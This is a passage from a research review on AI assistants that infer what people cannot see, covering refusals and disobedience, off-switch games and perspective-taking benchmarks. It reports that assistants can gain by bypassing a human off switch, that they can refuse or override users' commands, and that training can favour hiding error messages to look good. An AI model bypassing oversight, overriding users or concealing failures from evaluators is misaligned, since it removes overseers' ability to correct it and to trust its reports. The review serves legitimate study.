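One objection is paternalism. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. The owner already knows about the alcohol and the drinking, so the robot is substituting its judgement for the owner's rather than supplying missing information.

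Slavkovik and colleagues want every refusal to come with reasons. They would let users override a refusal that protects only the user, such as a surgical robot's objection to a risky approach that the surgeon thinks necessary, but not one that protects bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. Yet they would also give the user no override when a robot guide dog refuses to cross in front of a car running a red light, although the user is the one in danger.

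The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether the person knows about the danger. The surgeon has seen the risk and accepted it, but the blind pedestrian doesn't know about the car. An override is meaningful only once the person knows what the assistant knows. An assistant should therefore usually explain the danger first and let the person decide, but it should refuse outright when there is no time to explain before the harm occurs.

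A second objection is that the assistant may be wrong. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and an assistant refuses 99% of the dangerous ones but also 5% of the safe ones. About five out of six of its refusals would be mistakes, and users would probably learn to override it without listening.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of them is right, the robot can do better than one that always obeys. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one. For example, an assistant whose model leaves out catching the last train would treat an order to hurry as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient.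 Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models and erring on the side of obedience for now.

Their robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but intelligent disobedience concerns what the person cannot see. Someone who steps in front of a car they haven't seen doesn't want to be hit. It makes sense for an assistant to defer to people about where they want to go, but less sense to defer to them about whether the road is clear.

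Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured both kinds of error in a simulation where a robot receives commands of uncertain risk. Their basic trained robot let harm happen on 1.7% of risky commands and refused about 14 times per episode. When the robot had worse information, in stress tests with noisier risk estimates and unfamiliar simulated users, harm rose to 9.9% and refusals to about 28. In the ordinary setting, removing the robot's options to ask for clarification and suggest an alternative raised harm from 1.7% to 5.0% and made its refusals much less accurate.

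Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to rate robots in short written scenarios. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied and above 6 when it refused, whether it expressed concern or offered a safer alternative. Every scenario involved a clearly risky request, so the ratings do not show how people react when a robot refuses a safe one.

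The third objection is loss of human control. Mirsky points out that people already trick language models into bypassing their safeguards, and that they could exploit a general ability to disobey in the same way. This ability also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an accident. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that users accept liability when they override a refusal. Mirsky wants clear limits on when an agent may act alone, and wants its human designers to keep "ultimate control", which would not necessarily give control to the person crossing the road.

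### When an assistant should wait for permission

The clearest version of the control problem is whether a machine will let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It loses nothing by waiting if the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows.

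In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share the same goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such a game and drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant does. In the paper's example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

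| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should say no on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The person can then infer from any request that the code is new, and should still say yes only on version 2.0. So an assistant can do best by sometimes bypassing the off switch, even when it shares the person's goals completely and the person is perfectly rational.

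Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always waiting if its observations add nothing to the person's, and loses nothing by never waiting if the person's observations add nothing to its own. No simple rule covers the cases in between. Better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can mean that the assistant should wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but less often if the person can see the whole number.

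Communication has a similar effect. An assistant that can convey everything it has observed never loses anything by waiting for instructions, but one that can convey only part of it can end up waiting less than one that can't communicate at all. This supports describing the car to the pedestrian and letting them decide, if there is time. If there isn't, waiting for instructions leaves the decision to someone who cannot see the car.

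The model has only one round and no penalty for asking the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) considers when to use human oversight if its capacity is limited. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff in such a model may leave out things the person cares about, so a higher score does not always justify bypassing the switch.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) responds by ranking the assistant's objectives. Deferring to the human comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. If the gaps between the objectives' weights are large enough, the assistant always waits, however the information is divided. In the file example, that means accepting an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

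Nayebi proves that an assistant can accept human control without benefiting the human, and vice versa. His design provides both if the human switches the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and if stopping is not harmful on average. The second condition is reasonable for an assistant that is deleting files but much less so for one steering someone through traffic.

### Hiding things to help

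Even a perfectly helpful assistant can have reason to hide information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. They define interfering with observations as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

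In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It cannot send a message but can remove entries from the list, so its best option is to remove the incompatible ones. Any version the person picks will then work.

Emmons and colleagues use this to show that in some games every optimal strategy includes actions that interfere. They then prove that interference is never necessary if it is judged by the assistant's whole strategy instead of by single actions. A person learns more from the short list than from the full one if they know that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, but otherwise they just lose some entries. The assistant also never needs to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can freely tell the person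 everything.

These results assume that people play optimally. Emmons and colleagues show that human error can be a separate reason to hide information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person can learn which is better and by how much from a manual, or only which is better from a summary. In their model, people make more mistakes when the difference looks small. With the manual, the person gets about 3.86 on average. With the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4, so they choose it more often and average about 3.93. The gain is tiny, and it depends on a model of human error that Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

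### Hiding things to look good

The assistants in those games hide information for the person's benefit. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how training can produce assistants that hide information in ways that harm the person. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model towards behaviour that people rate highly. People who see only part of what the model did can rate only how good its behaviour looks to them.

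Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. Reporting errors is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0. But when the log is empty, the user cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they would value an empty log at −0.6 and hiding errors at 2.7 on average, so training would favour hiding them. With these numbers, training would favour honesty only if the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

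Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if training selects the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, and the truly best behaviour looks worse, then the selected behaviour has at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is making the evaluator overestimate results more than the best behaviour would. The second, overjustification, is sacrificing real value to avoid being underestimated. An assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work is overjustifying.

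Modelling the evaluator's limited view can help. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for what the evaluator could see and believed found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, where the method failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings gave no evidence that hiding them was bad. The method also used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would know for a real person.

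### The same estimate can protect or conceal

An agent can use an estimate of what a person cannot see to protect them or to hide things from them. It can use the observation function to find dangers outside the person's view and then warn or stop them, but it can also use the function to find actions the person will not notice. For example, the filter by Fu and colleagues described earlier can steer a robot either into or out of a person's sight.

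The ability is therefore not safe in itself, and greater accuracy improves both uses. Whether it protects people depends on the agent's objective and on whether people can find out what the agent withholds. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have hidden something and let users override the choice. That would work well for a filtered list of software versions, but an assistant rewarded in training for hiding its errors might withhold the disclosure too.

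## Tests of whether AI models can work out what another person sees

An assistant has to work out what someone can and cannot see before it can use that knowledge to protect them or to hide things from them. The simplest test of this ability is to show an AI model a scene and ask what a person in it can see. The test does not measure whether the model would then protect that person.

Most of these tests use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Companies replace these models often, so many published failures come from models that are now out of date. The best recent models usually answer simple questions about what a person can see correctly, but they are much less reliable when asked what a person believes after missing part of an event.

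### From stories to pictures

The earliest tests used only text. Researchers gave language models stories like the one about Max and his chocolate and asked where Max would look. Models soon did well, and in 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in them. Tomer Ullman responded the same year with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. If the boxes in Max's story are made of glass, for example, Max can see where the chocolate is when he comes back, but a model that has only learned how such stories usually end will still give the familiar, wrong answer. Prunty and colleagues point out that training data contains many similar stories and that models can often score well through shallow associations. The stories also tend to state who saw what, which an assistant in a street would have to work out for itself.

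Newer models are much more consistent on the standard stories. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let your own knowledge affect your estimate of what someone else thinks. Models read about an object that had moved without a character's knowledge, then gave the probability that the character would look in each container. At every level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 put about 100% on the place where the character had reason to expect the object and 0% on its true location. The older GPT-4o put only 43% on the expected place in one version of the story and about 77% in others. GPT-5 did equally well with images. These results are for one well-known kind of story, so they do not show how GPT-5 would handle unfamiliar alterations.

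### How researchers build the questions

Prunty and colleagues' pictures of a person and a symbol on the floor test both levels of perspective taking with questions that have a definite answer. For level 1, a program places the symbol either inside a 60-degree cone in front of the person or behind their back, and the model answers "Can the person see the number or letter?" For level 2, the person can always see the symbol, and the question is "What number or letter can the person see?" If the person faces the opposite way from the viewer, a 6 in the picture looks like a 9 to them.

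The program also turns the person through a full circle. When the person and the viewer face the same way, a model can answer the level-2 question correctly by reporting its own view. If it does well at that angle and badly at others, it is probably not taking the person's perspective.

It is harder to be sure what a model is responding to when a test uses real photographs. Tripathi (2026) photographed each scene in *VB* twice, with one physical change between the shots. In a typical item, the model must say whether Pat is looking at the mug. The right answer is no for one photograph and yes for the other, so a model that relies on what people usually do with mugs will get one of them wrong. However, only 27 of the 100 scenes concern what someone in the picture is looking at or knows. The rest are about what the camera can see, so a model's overall score is a weak measure of perspective taking.

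### The monkey behind the card

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested level 2 with a set of photographs called FlipSet. Each photograph shows an upright card with characters printed on the side facing the camera and a plush monkey sitting behind it. The model must choose what the monkey sees on the card. The answer counted as correct is always the string turned through 180 degrees, so "nod" becomes "pou". If the camera sees "81", the options are "18" (counted as correct), "81" (the camera's own view), "78" (similar to the correct answer) and "87" (unrelated). Each model answers 336 questions, made up of 28 strings with their options in 12 different orders.

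A model that guessed would score 25%. The 103 models averaged 9%, and 91% of the models did worse than guessing. The best scored 34%. About 76% of all answers repeated what the camera saw. (The abstract gives 76% as the share of errors, but that share is about 83% in the full breakdown of answers.) Random mistakes would not push scores so far below chance, so the models must have been systematically reporting their own view. Some did so even while reasoning aloud, including one that explained that the monkey was looking at the back of the card "but the number doesn't change".

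Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same photographs to find out which part of the full task was difficult. The models averaged 90% at recognising that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They averaged 26%, barely better than guessing, at rotating the string when the monkey's view was not involved. On the full task they averaged 10%.

Most of these models therefore lacked one of the two skills, but a few had both and still could not combine them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and rotated about half the strings correctly, so it should have got about half of the monkey questions right, but it got only 34%. InternVL2.5-38B also always recognised that the views differed and rotated about half the strings correctly, but it scored only 31% on the full task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the separate abilities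 but fail to integrate them. That conclusion fits these two models, but it fits the group less well because the group did so badly on rotation.

FlipSet also treats the view from behind an upright card as a 180-degree rotation, which would be right only if the card lay flat between two people. From behind an upright card, you see a mirror image of the print if the card is see-through, and no print at all if it isn't. The difference hardly matters for "81", but a "q" becomes "b" when rotated and "p" in a mirror. One model answered "p" because the monkey was looking from the opposite side, and Wang and colleagues marked it wrong. FlipSet may therefore understate what some models can do, though probably not by much. Even if every answer in the "similar" category were correct, average accuracy would rise only to 17%, and repeating the camera's view would still be a mistake.

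FlipSet's results cover openly available models such as Llama, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The bias may also be fairly easy to train away. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports doing so by adding "perspective tokens" to LLaVA 1.5, an older open model.

### Turning the person round

Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on their rotating figure, using 3,000 pictures for each kind of question. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer directly, while o4-mini and o3 work through a problem before answering.

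On level 1, where guessing would score 50%, o4-mini was almost perfect when the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, but fell to about 82% when the person faced sideways. The other reasoning model, o3, scored 75% to 79% at every angle. Level 2 was much harder. The table shows the share of correct answers about which symbol the person saw, by the angle between the directions the person and the viewer faced.

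| Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini seems to have answered from its own viewpoint, as the FlipSet models did. The reasoning models did best when the person faced them, which is the position people find hardest. Prunty and colleagues think these models used a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 whenever the person faces them. The shortcut fails when the person faces sideways, because the symbol then lies on its side in the picture and the model has to work out which way to turn it.

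Some of the errors may come from misjudging which way the person was facing. In a control question about the colour of the wall the person faced, o3 was right only 72% of the time, or 80% excluding ambiguous cases where the person faced a corner. It made these mistakes even with an arrow showing the line of sight, which the researchers had added because models could not tell from above which way the person was looking.

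The wording of the question also affected accuracy. In the level-1 pictures, the person could see the symbol exactly when it was in front of them, so "Can the person see it?" and "Is it in front of or behind the person?" have equivalent answers. Yet as the angle grew, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40% to 74% on the first wording and stayed between 52% and 57% on the second. The choice between these wordings made little difference for the other three models. Wording had a larger effect in the Director Task, where average accuracy on "leftmost" and "rightmost" was above 84% for instructions "from your point of view" but 28% for "from my point of view", the only one of the two that requires the model to swap left and right.

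### Reading where someone is looking

An assistant has to judge where people in a street are looking from their heads and eyes. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two to four objects, and asked models which object he was looking at.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
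|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The figures for people come from 59 participants who saw a separate but similarly difficult set of photographs. In some of the pictures, the man moved only his eyes. When these pictures showed three or four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 chose the one his head was pointing at more often than the one he was looking at, and the direction of his eyes hardly affected its choices. Sharper images did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since people in most photographs on the internet probably face what they are looking at.

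Judging where someone is looking from the direction of their head will usually work for the same reason, but it fails in cases that matter for safety. For example, a pedestrian facing the road but looking at a phone would seem to be watching the traffic. However, the test may have understated GPT-5.2's ability, because the instructions required models to answer with only a letter and show no reasoning. All the main photographs also show the same man.

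In *LookAnything*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more varied pictures. When asked to choose from a list what a person was looking at, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 61% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The researchers' own much smaller model, also called LookAnything, was trained to read gaze and scored 76%, though it had the advantage of training on examples from the same image collections as the test. The models were almost equal at judging whether someone was making eye contact with the person wearing the camera. Gemini scored 84%, GPT 82% and LookAnything 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

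*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. General-purpose models were far worse than specialised ones at pinpointing where a person was looking, but much closer to them at judging whether two people were looking at each other or at the same thing. That is encouraging for driverless cars, which often most need to know whether a pedestrian is looking at the car.

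### The newest models

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave the most recent models a broader test. It placed two agents in simulated homes, showed the models only what one agent saw, and asked them 1,172 questions, mostly about what the other agent could see, knew or would do. The simulator records where everything is and which way each agent faces, so a program can calculate the right answers. In a sample level-1 question, the options are a television, a coffee table, a TV stand and a chair. The first agent can see all four, but the second can see only the TV stand.

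The table shows results when models answered directly, without first writing notes on the scene.

| What the model had to work out | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the other agent can see | 82% | 75% | 53% |
| What is or isn't hidden from it by obstacles | 71% | 65% | 48% |
| Which picture shows its view | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| Which object it never saw at several moments | 63% | 57% | 43% |
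| What it has seen so far | 42% | 61% | 36% |
| Where it believes an object is after a possible move | 43% | 23% | 20% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first four rows. The later questions offer up to eight options for what the agent has seen and up to five for where it believes the object is. On the last row, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than guessing among five options. Writing notes first raised Gemini's score on that row from 43% to 71%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell to 21%. Yin and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude Fable models.

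All three models were much better at inferring beliefs from behaviour. For example, if an agent collecting beer bottles checks a refrigerator and closes it without taking anything, the agent must believe there is no beer inside. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of such questions right, Gemini 88% and Claude 82%. Each question includes the rule the agent follows when it searches, which removes the main difficulty of reading real people's behaviour.

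The researchers who designed the test averaged 94% on a sample of 70 questions from the whole test, though other people might well score lower. Answering the same questions directly, Gemini scored 71%, GPT-6 Astra 61% and Claude 53%.

A further experiment suggests that GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty is extracting the scene from images. Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with written records of where everything was and what each agent did. The model still had to work out who could have seen what. Its accuracy on 280 questions rose from 61% to 87%. It chose the visible object 95% of the time, up from 75%, and identified what the other agent had seen 85% of the time, up from 60%. The records also contain facts that the videos do not show, so part of the improvement comes from the extra information.

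Even with these records, GPT-6 Astra got only 45% of the questions about moved objects right. In one example, the other agent has seen identical bottles on two desks. It doesn't see someone pick one up, but it sees a bottle arrive somewhere else. It cannot tell which desk that bottle came from, so it does not know whether the one on the left-hand desk is still there. The correct answer is that the agent is uncertain, but the model gave that answer on only five of 14 such questions. On the other nine, it said the agent had a definite belief. An assistant that makes this mistake about people will confuse ignorance with false belief, and so wrongly predict what they do next.

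GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake on another kind of question. In these questions, an agent comes back from a partly hidden walk and asks for "the toy", and the model has to work out from the timing which of two toys the agent could have found. The model answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, although ten of them had a definite answer.

### Answering when asked

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on a real street. The scenes are staged, usually with one other person or agent and a few easily recognised objects. In SpatialToM, an agent that gets a clear glimpse of an object counts as having seen it, and in Prunty and colleagues' pictures anything inside the cone is visible. So neither test includes an inattentive person, like the pedestrian who looks at a car without noticing it.

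The questions also tell the model whose view to consider. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-6 without that hint in a small experiment with two videos. The model and a partner must each collect an object from a different cabinet, at the same time and without talking. The partner has seen only one of the objects being put away, a different one in each video, and will go to that cabinet. GPT-6 correctly answered separate questions about where both objects were and where the partner would go. But when asked only to plan its own move, it chose the same cabinet in both videos, including the one where the partner was heading there. Two plans from one scenario are only an illustration, but they show that a model can correctly answer a question about what someone knows and then fail to use the answer.

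## Tests of whether AI models act on what another person does not know

Larger tests than the one with GPT-6 and the two cabinets compare what models report about a person's knowledge with how they predict the person will act, or with how the models themselves act. Models up to 2025 often reported the person's knowledge correctly but then made predictions or acted as if the person knew everything. The best recent models do much better on some of these tests, and part of the earlier failure may have come from how researchers asked the questions. Hardly any tests check whether a model warns someone because that person has not noticed a danger.

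### The mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story leaves out what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to work out that she can't see into a closed can. It then answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould (no), whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould (pay), and whether paying would be reasonable (yes).

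Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The behaviour question matters most for protection, because an assistant that predicts Mary will report the mould has no reason to tell her about it. GPT-4o got this question wrong on another story, in which Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the snake was dangerous. It did not account for the fact that the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

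The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness and 22.1% on behaviour, which looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of who knows what. The judgement question has a different problem, because a model might call Mary's purchase unreasonable simply because buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea.

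Still, the larger models had the information they needed. When Gu and colleagues added a model's own answer about awareness to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and asking the models to think step by step helped on most questions but left a large gap. So these models could often use the fact that Mary was unaware when the prompt included it, but they did not reliably use it otherwise.

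### The same mistake in people

Adults also sometimes fail to use what they know about another person's view, as Boaz Keysar and colleagues showed in 2000 with the Director Task. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, and the director cannot see into some of them. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a slot hidden from the director, so the director must mean a larger one that both people can see. The procedure makes clear that only objects visible to both are part of the game, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden candle.

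How often people reach for the hidden object depends on the version of the task. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which adults reached for it 24% of the time and children of about six 52%. Adults make fewer errors when there is no director and they follow a simple rule that excludes the same objects. Their difficulty therefore has something to do with keeping another person's view in mind while acting, not just with ignoring some of the slots.

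### Does asking what the director sees help?

Zhang and colleagues gave a version of the Director Task to nine vision-language models. Each of their twelve scenes shows coloured blocks on a table, with a director on the far side and a partition that hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says to move the largest block, the model should choose the largest block the director can see.

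When Zhang and colleagues asked only which block to move, the nine models were right 12.0% of the time and chose the hidden block 77.8% of the time. Seven models got every scene wrong, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got them all right. The models averaged 71.3% on a separate prompt that asked only which blocks the director could see. The researchers retested six of the failing models with nothing hidden from the director, and each got at least 11 of 12 scenes right, so trouble with the picture or the word "largest" does not explain the difference.

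Zhang and colleagues then asked the two questions together, first what the director could see and then which block to move. Correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%, but the gain varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct scenes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0 and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 1 to 2. These results suggest that many models could take the director's view into account but needed a prompt to do so, much as in SimpleToM.

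Guo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found the opposite. Their 160 scenes are similar, but the blocks are numbered, the partition always hides the largest block, and the model answers with a number. They ran each scene five times per model with the question about what the director sees and five times without it. The table gives the share of replies that chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt included the question and stated that the director neither knows about the hidden block nor refers to it.

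| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |

Asking the six GPT models what the director could see made them choose the wrong block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, although they mostly answered that question correctly. Two other models, Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B, showed no clear change.

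Both studies tested GPT-5.5, and their results were similar with the question but very different without it. With the question, the model chose correctly in 10 of 12 scenes (83%) in Zhang and colleagues' study and in 80% of replies in Guo and colleagues' study. Without the question, it chose correctly in none of Zhang and colleagues' 12 scenes and in 93% of Guo and colleagues' replies.

One plausible reason is that Zhang and colleagues' models answered the plain request without reasoning first, so the extra question gave them a chance to reason about the director. Guo and colleagues' models all reasoned before answering and mostly did well without help, so they had little room to improve. But the studies also used different scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which difference matters.

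### Why a correct report can come before a wrong move

Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how models interpret the request that follows. After answering a question about the director's view, a model may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view, in which the largest block is the one hidden from the director.

Several comparisons support this explanation. Asking first how many blocks were on the table, instead of what the director could see, hardly changed how often the GPT models chose the hidden block, so the visibility question did not work just because the models answered a question first. Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points. When the request was only to say which block the director meant, asking about visibility first made almost no difference.

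Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning is consistent with the other evidence, though written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. In that reasoning, "largest" meant largest in the model's own view in 39% of cases with the question and 12% without it. In 318 of the model's 334 choices of the hidden block, the reasoning had stated that the director could not see that block.

Earlier researchers had treated a correct report combined with a choice of the hidden block as a failure. Adding the statement about what the director knows and means reduced this pattern to fewer than 1% of replies. Both parts of the statement were needed. The pattern still appeared in up to 16.3% of a model's replies with only the part about what the director knows, and in up to 10.9% with only the part about what the director's words refer to. Even with the full statement, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6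 Luna chose the right block in only 53% and 56% of replies. They usually erred by choosing a visible block with a higher number painted on it.

Guo and colleagues are right that a correct report followed by a wrong move does not prove that a model is unable to use another person's perspective. A researcher who wants to show this inability needs to run the same test without asking for the report. But people who ask for help don't normally explain that they know nothing about objects they cannot see, and an assistant whose choice depends on that explanation is unreliable even if it has the ability. Developers who tell an assistant to first list what the user can see may also find that it does not act more considerately.

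GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, may no longer have this problem. It chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies when asked the question. Guo and colleagues never tested it without the question, so their results don't show whether asking affected its choices.

The criticism does not undermine SimpleToM's main result, because Gu and colleagues measured the gap with separate questions. When they included a model's answer about awareness in the prompt, the model's predictions improved.

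### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, looked inside the models for the gap between knowing and acting. They used a game called Relay Chain, in which three agents cooperate on a grid. Two hold levers that keep gates open while the third, the traveller, passes through both. If a lever-holder lets go too early, the gate closes on the traveller, while holding on too long only causes a delay.

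Each agent can see five squares in any direction. A lever-holder close to its gate sees the traveller cross and should then let go. A lever-holder farther away cannot see the crossing and should keep holding, even if the traveller is already through. The model gets four to eight pictures of the game and answers separate questions about whether the lever-holder saw the crossing, whether it is in a position to know about the crossing, and whether it should let go.

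Majumdar and colleagues then used two methods from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing its input. Their probes distinguished true from false statements about what an agent had seen with 78% to 94% accuracy. Steering means adding the pattern the probe found to the activations, or subtracting it, to see whether the model's answers change. If a model uses its information about what the lever-holder saw to decide what the lever-holder should do, steering that information should change the decision.

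Steering mostly did not change the models' answers about letting go. For one of the lever-holders, reversing the direction of steering changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what the lever-holder had seen, depending on the model. It changed none of the answers about letting go in two of the models and about 5% in the other two, where the changes cancelled out. The same method did change answers in an unrelated test about the number, shape and colour of objects, so the method itself was working. Majumdar and colleagues also tried twelve prompts, but no model reliably followed the rule for letting go, even when a prompt spelled it out.

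They conclude that the models hold information about the agents' beliefs but do not use it to choose their actions. That may be so, but the probe scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because a probe may extract information that the model cannot use, even to answer a direct question. When the crossing happened out of a lever-holder's view, the models correctly said that the lever-holder had not seen it only 2% to 31% of the time. The models seem to have answered according to whether the traveller had crossed, rather than whether the lever-holder could see it.

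The measure of action could also have missed an effect of steering, because the researchers counted only reversed answers. Before any steering, all four models always answered that both lever-holders should keep holding. Steering might have lowered their confidence in that answer without reversing it.

The criticism by Guo and colleagues does not affect the main result, because Majumdar and colleagues did not ask for a report before asking about the action. It could affect the few prompts that told the models to first work out what the lever-holder could see, but the models also failed without those prompts. A more important limit is that all four models are small and openly available, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, so CARD gives little idea of how GPT-6 or Claude would behave.

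### Agents that can move and ask

In the Director Task, the model sees more than the person does. An assistant at work will often face the reverse as well, when the person can see something it cannot. *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025) and *PerspAct* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model, o3-mini, in a simulated household described in text. A director who cannot move asks for an object, such as a tie. The model can move around, look into containers, ask the director questions and take an object.

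Patania and colleagues found that the model did well when it only had to ignore something the director couldn't see. If it could see two ties and the director could see only one, it always took the one they could both see. It did badly when it had to consider that there might be a tie it couldn't see itself. In one scene, it could see only the wrong tie while the director could see both, and it almost always took the wrong one first. In another, each of them could see a different tie, and the model's first choice was wrong every time if it acted directly and 60% of the time if it reasoned between actions.

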